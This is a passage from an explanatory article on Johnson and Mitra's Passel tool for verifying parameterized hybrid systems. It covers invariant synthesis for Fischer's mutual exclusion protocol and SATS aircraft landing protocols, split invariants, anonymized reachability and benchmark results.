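Johnson and Mitra implemented the checks in a first version of Passel, which passes them to the SMT solver Z3. They ran the SATS checks on systems of 2 to 100 aircraft, far beyond the values of N₀ computed above. An inductiveness check can handle so many aircraft because it avoids exploring the reachable states, which is usually infeasible for systems of that size. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) tested SATS and several other protocols, using a different model and an ordinary model checker. The time grew roughly exponentially with the number of processes, and every protocol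 exceeded the 30-minute limit with more than nine processes. That work obtained its proofs for all N from bounds below six.

Johnson and Mitra also planted an error in the protocol, which Passel caught. The error made an aircraft waiting to start check *last* instead of *next*. Suppose aircraft 1, 2 and 3 have joined the queue in that order, and aircraft 1 has just begun its approach. Aircraft 2 should wait for it, but with the error, aircraft 2 checks the position of aircraft 3 instead, so the rule allows it to start directly behind aircraft 1.

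When this kind of check fails, it can mean that the protocol is wrong, or only that the invariant is too weak and Z3 started from a state that the protocol never reaches. Mutual exclusion alone, for example, is too weak an invariant for Fischer's protocol. In such cases, users of the 2012 version of Passel had to find a stronger invariant themselves.

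## 2013 onwards: finding the invariants automatically

In 2012, Passel's users still had to supply invariants such as the three lemmas for Fischer's protocol. In August 2013, *Invariant Synthesis for Verification of Parameterized Cyber-Physical Systems* (Johnson and Mitra, 2013) and Johnson's dissertation described a way for the program to search for invariants automatically.

Arons, Pnueli and colleagues introduced the idea in 2001. If a protocol is safe for every N, the reason is often visible with three or four agents. The method therefore computes what a small network can do, works out what is always true of one or two of its agents, and guesses that the same is true in networks of every size. A separate check accepts the guess only if it is inductive. Arons and colleagues called the resulting statements invisible invariants because a computer can produce and check them without the user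 seeing them.

The original scheme used finite-state model checking for both exploring and checking, which does not cover clocks or positions that can take any real value. Johnson and Mitra kept the scheme but used PHAVer, a program that computes the reachable states of hybrid automata, for the exploring and Z3 for the checking.

### From three agents to any number

For Fischer's protocol with N = 3, PHAVer's result is in effect a long list of cases, each giving the modes of all three agents, the value of g and linear inequalities for the clocks. In one case, agent 1 is critical, agent 2 is waiting, agent 3 is idle and g = 1.

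Passel projects this list onto agent 1, which means that it deletes everything about agents 2 and 3. In every remaining case in which agent 1 is critical, g = 1. Passel then replaces the number 1 by a variable, which gives a candidate for any number of agents:

*for all i: if i is critical, then g = i.*

This step is safe with three agents, because the agents are interchangeable and whatever is always true of agent 1 is always true of the other two, but it is a guess when there are more than three.

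Z3 now searches for a state in which the candidate is true and a step that makes it false. It finds a state in which agent i is critical, g = i and agent j is trying, and a step in which j writes its own identity into g. Like mutual exclusion itself, the candidate is true for every N but not inductive.

Projecting onto two agents keeps more information, including two facts about how the agents relate. Whenever agent 1 is critical, agent 2 is idle or waiting. Whenever agent 1 is waiting with g = 1 and agent 2 is trying, x₁ ≤ x₂. These facts and the earlier one, with i and j in place of 1 and 2, are the three lemmas of the hand proof, which are inductive together. With imperfect clocks, the projection contains the hand proof's weaker inequality instead of x₁ ≤ x₂, so nobody has to work out the correction.

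### How the guess can fail

Starting from two agents would not have been enough. With N = 2, whenever both agents are waiting, g holds the identity of one of them, because one of them wrote last. This would generalize to the statement that if any agents i and j are both waiting, then g is i or j, which is false if a third agent writes after them. With N = 3, PHAVer's list includes the case in which g holds the third agent's identity, so the false statement is never generated. But no general rule gives the right starting size for a new protocol.

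Statements about one or two agents can also be too weak. Suppose a protocol lets two agents use a resource at once but never three. If three agents did use it at once, each pair among them would still be in a state the protocol allows, so no statement about pairs can rule this out, even one derived from a network of a hundred agents. Ruling it out requires projecting onto three agents, which makes the candidate invariant longer and the check slower.

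A third difficulty is that the projection contains many details irrelevant to safety, such as exact clock limits in some unimportant combination of modes, because it is the strongest statement about a pair that is true in the small network. If any step fails to preserve one of these details, the whole candidate fails, even if a simpler statement would have passed. PHAVer may also never finish, since reachability is undecidable for rectangular automata in general.

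A wrong guess wastes time but does not lead Passel to accept an unsafe protocol, provided that the check covers every N. This condition matters because of the gap in the small model theorem. A candidate generalized from a small network is true in that network by construction, so a check that covers only slightly larger networks might miss the size at which the candidate fails.

### Split invariants

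Passel's second method looks for split invariants. In the general literature, a split invariant is a set of statements, one for each agent, that are inductive together. Each statement concerns only its agent's own variables and the shared variables. A program can build such a set without computing the joint states of the network.

*Anonymized Reachability of Hybrid Automata Networks* (Johnson and Mitra, 2014) uses a simpler relative of Fischer's protocol as its running example. Each agent is resting, trying or critical. A resting agent may claim the resource only if g is free, and it checks g and writes its own identity into g in a single step. After a delay it becomes critical, and later it returns to resting and sets g to free.

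Leaving the clocks aside, start with what is true of agent i at the beginning: it is resting and g is free. Its own steps add two possibilities, trying with g = i and critical with g = i. Steps by other agents add one more, in which i is resting and g holds another identity. Could another agent change g while i is trying or critical? To claim g, the other agent would need to find it free. To release g, it would have to be critical itself, which according to its own statement means that g holds its identity. Neither is possible while g = i, so nothing more is added. The final statement for each agent is

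*either i is resting and g is not i, or i is trying or critical and g = i.*

As in Fischer's protocol, this implies mutual exclusion for any N.

This takes less computation than exploring even three agents jointly, but it discards any relation between the private variables of two agents. Fischer's protocol depends on such a relation, the clock comparison xᵢ ≤ xⱼ, so the statements for that protocol would have to be about pairs of agents.

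### Passel and its benchmarks

A Passel user writes one file describing a single agent's modes, variables, permitted steps and rates of change. To search for invariants, the user also chooses N, the size of the small network. Passel translates the network into PHAVer's format, reads back the reachable states, and uses Z3 to generate candidate invariants and check them. By default it projects the reachable states onto one agent and onto two. Other modes check an invariant the user supplies, as in 2012, or search for split invariants. A check normally stops at the first failure. The user can turn this off, which makes the check slower but helps when repairing a candidate by hand.

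The University of Illinois page for Passel lists results for eight models. In the table, "timed" means perfect clocks, "rectangular" means imperfect clocks, and all times are in seconds.

| Model | PHAVer | Finding candidates | Checking them | Safety proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer, rectangular | 1.81 | 9.69 | 138.98 | yes |
| Fischer, rectangular, with a bug | 9.88 | 34.30 | 6,578.32 | no |
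| Fischer, timed | 1.31 | 8.52 | 64.95 | yes |
| Fischer, timed, with a bug | 2.12 | 19.59 | 4,169.07 | no |
| Simple SATS | 1.72 | 4.54 | 14.70 | yes |
| Sided SATS | 7.47 | 13.95 | 81.10 | yes |
| TMux (mutual exclusion) | 0.71 | 3.19 | 20.01 | yes |
| MUX-SEM (mutual exclusion) | 0.20 | 1.68 | 1.39 | yes |

Passel proved each of the six correct models safe in less than three minutes. It found inductive invariants about single agents and about pairs of agents in all eight models, including the two faulty ones, because a protocol with a bug still has properties that are always true. In the faulty models, these invariants were not strong enough to imply mutual exclusion.

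Checking takes most of the time. For rectangular Fischer, it takes about 14 times as long as finding the candidates, and imperfect clocks roughly double the checking time. Both aerospace models are versions of SATS. Sided SATS, which, as its name suggests, distinguishes the two sides of the approach, takes more than five times as long to check as the simple version.

The faulty models are by far the slowest, at nearly two hours for one and well over an hour for the other. This is probably because a protocol with a bug can reach more kinds of states, which makes the candidates longer. PHAVer's times are consistent with this, since the bug raises them from 1.81 to 9.88 seconds in the rectangular case. A designer who is only looking for bugs may not need the long check. If the constants A and B are in the wrong order, for example, two agents are enough for a violation, so the states that PHAVer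 computes for a small network already include it.

The benchmarks are small and favour the method, because in all of them the agents are interchangeable and the property to prove concerns two agents at a time. They do not include the 2010 traffic protocol, which Johnson and Mitra had proposed as a test case for automatic verification. That protocol would not fit easily, because an agent in Passel has a fixed list of variables and the protocol's agents, cells of road, hold varying numbers of vehicles.

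Whether Passel can prove a given invariant of a protocol also depends on the version of Z3. Z3 proves that a candidate invariant is inductive by showing that no counterexample exists, but it may return "unknown" instead. From version 4.3.0 on, it returned "unknown" for some queries that earlier versions had settled, so Passel's developers advised users to stay with version 4.1. An "unknown" can make a proof fail, but it never makes a false proof pass.

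### Counting agents instead of naming them

Computing the reachable states becomes a bottleneck when the small network must have more than three or four agents. PHAVer treats agents as distinct even when they are interchangeable. If one of 30 agents has claimed the resource, PHAVer needs 30 versions of the state, one for each agent that might have claimed it. With three modes per agent, 30 agents have 3³⁰ joint modes, about 206 trillion. Counting only how many agents are in each mode reduces this to 496 combinations.

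Johnson and Mitra built a search on this observation and called it anonymized reachability. An anonymized state divides the agents into classes and records for each class a formula and the number of agents that satisfy it. A separate formula describes the shared variables. In the simpler mutual exclusion protocol with N = 30, one such state is

*29 agents: resting, x > 0; 1 agent: trying, x = 0; g is the identity of the trying agent.*

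The search starts with a single class of 30 resting agents whose clocks are at 0. When time passes, all the clocks advance together, so Passel has to update every class for the same unknown duration. The class then still has 30 members, now with x > 0. In finite-state systems, where symmetry methods were already common, one agent can usually move while the rest stay as they are.

When one agent claims the resource, Passel moves it into a class of its own, which produces the state above. The agent becomes critical after a while and later returns to resting with its clock at 0. Once more time passes, the formula "resting, x > 0" is true of this agent and the other 29. Z3 confirms that the two formulas are equivalent, and Passel merges the classes into the class of 30 that the search has already reached. The search therefore needs only a handful of anonymized states, and adding agents changes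 only the counts.

A class may have a formula that relates several of its members, because some situations can't be expressed by describing the agents individually. An example is "two agents are resting, and the clock of one is at least as high as that of the other". Protocols in which the agents' histories differ a lot need many classes, and for highly asymmetric protocols, memory can still grow exponentially with N.

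The computed set can include states that the real network never reaches. To decide whether a step is possible, the algorithm assumes that some agent in the class has suitable values, without checking that one does. It also records only whether two identities are equal or different, and it approximates the rectangular motion. Johnson and Mitra proved that the set contains every reachable state, so a proof of safety for that network is valid. As with MCMT's coarser model, however, an unsafe state in the set may be a false alarm.

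They compared this search with PHAVer on a laptop, in a virtual machine with 4 gigabytes of memory. On the simpler mutual exclusion protocol with seven agents, PHAVer needed more than three hours and over 1.3 gigabytes, while Passel needed about three seconds and 70 megabytes. PHAVer ran out of memory with eight agents on this protocol, and with eleven or more on every example. Passel handled 30 agents in a few seconds, and Johnson and Mitra went on to hundreds and thousands of agents.

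This protocol is an especially easy case because at most one agent is active at a time. Across all their examples, including a simplified SATS model, Johnson and Mitra describe the general range as tens of agents, with hundreds or more in some instances. PHAVer needed less memory than Passel for very small networks, because Passel has to load Z3 and other libraries before it starts.

The search fixes the number of agents, N, so a result for 1,000 agents proves nothing about 1,001. Its role in parameterized verification is to supply the reachable states from which Passel generalizes, and Johnson and Mitra planned for it to replace PHAVer in that role. This would have saved little total time on the published benchmarks, where PHAVer never took more than ten seconds and the checks took up to two hours. A faster search would matter more for protocols that behave differently once the group is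 large. For example, three aircraft can never fill a SATS queue that has room for four on the approach.

### Later work

Passel's last release was in April 2014. Its developers then stopped work on that version and planned a new one as a module of HyST, which translates hybrid-system models between the formats of different verification tools.

Mitra continued to work on groups of vehicles, but with other methods. The University of Illinois' *publications and preprints* page lists a 2014 paper with Muñoz and others on a protocol for parallel landings, and a 2015 paper with Ritwika Ghosh on automatically proving stabilization, which Johnson had proved by hand for the traffic protocol. It also lists Koord (2020), a language for programming and verifying distributed robots, and SkyTrakx (2021), a toolkit for simulating and verifying traffic management for unmanned aircraft. Verse (2023) is a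 Python library for analyzing scenarios with several agents. The user adds the agents one by one, so the analysis again covers a particular group rather than every N, but the motion can be much more realistic than rectangular dynamics allow.

From 2015 to 2017, Johnson ran a project for the US Air Force on emergent behaviour, which arises from the interaction of many agents. *Formal Modeling, Monitoring, and Control of Emergence in Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (Johnson, 2018) reports on that work, which again relied on reachability and inductive invariants. More recently, Johnson has concentrated on verifying AI systems, particularly neural networks used for perception or control in autonomous vehicles. He co-founded a yearly competition for tools that verify neural networks.

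Other groups have made the search for invariants more automatic where the agents are finite-state. *Structural Invariants for the Verification of Systems with Parameterized Architectures* (Bozga, Esparza and colleagues, 2020) describes a system by a logical formula that specifies which components may interact, such as neighbours in a ring, and infers a single invariant that covers every system size. These invariants were strong enough to verify many systems with any number of components, including mutual exclusion algorithms, protocols that keep processor caches consistent, and self-stabilizing algorithms. None of the components has a clock or a position, so the method does not directly cover an aircraft approaching to land.

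Redondi's doctoral thesis at the University of Trento is closer to Passel's method, using an SMT solver and inductive invariants for any number of components. The algorithms run in an extended version of the solver MathSAT, and Redondi applied them to benchmarks and a real piece of critical infrastructure.
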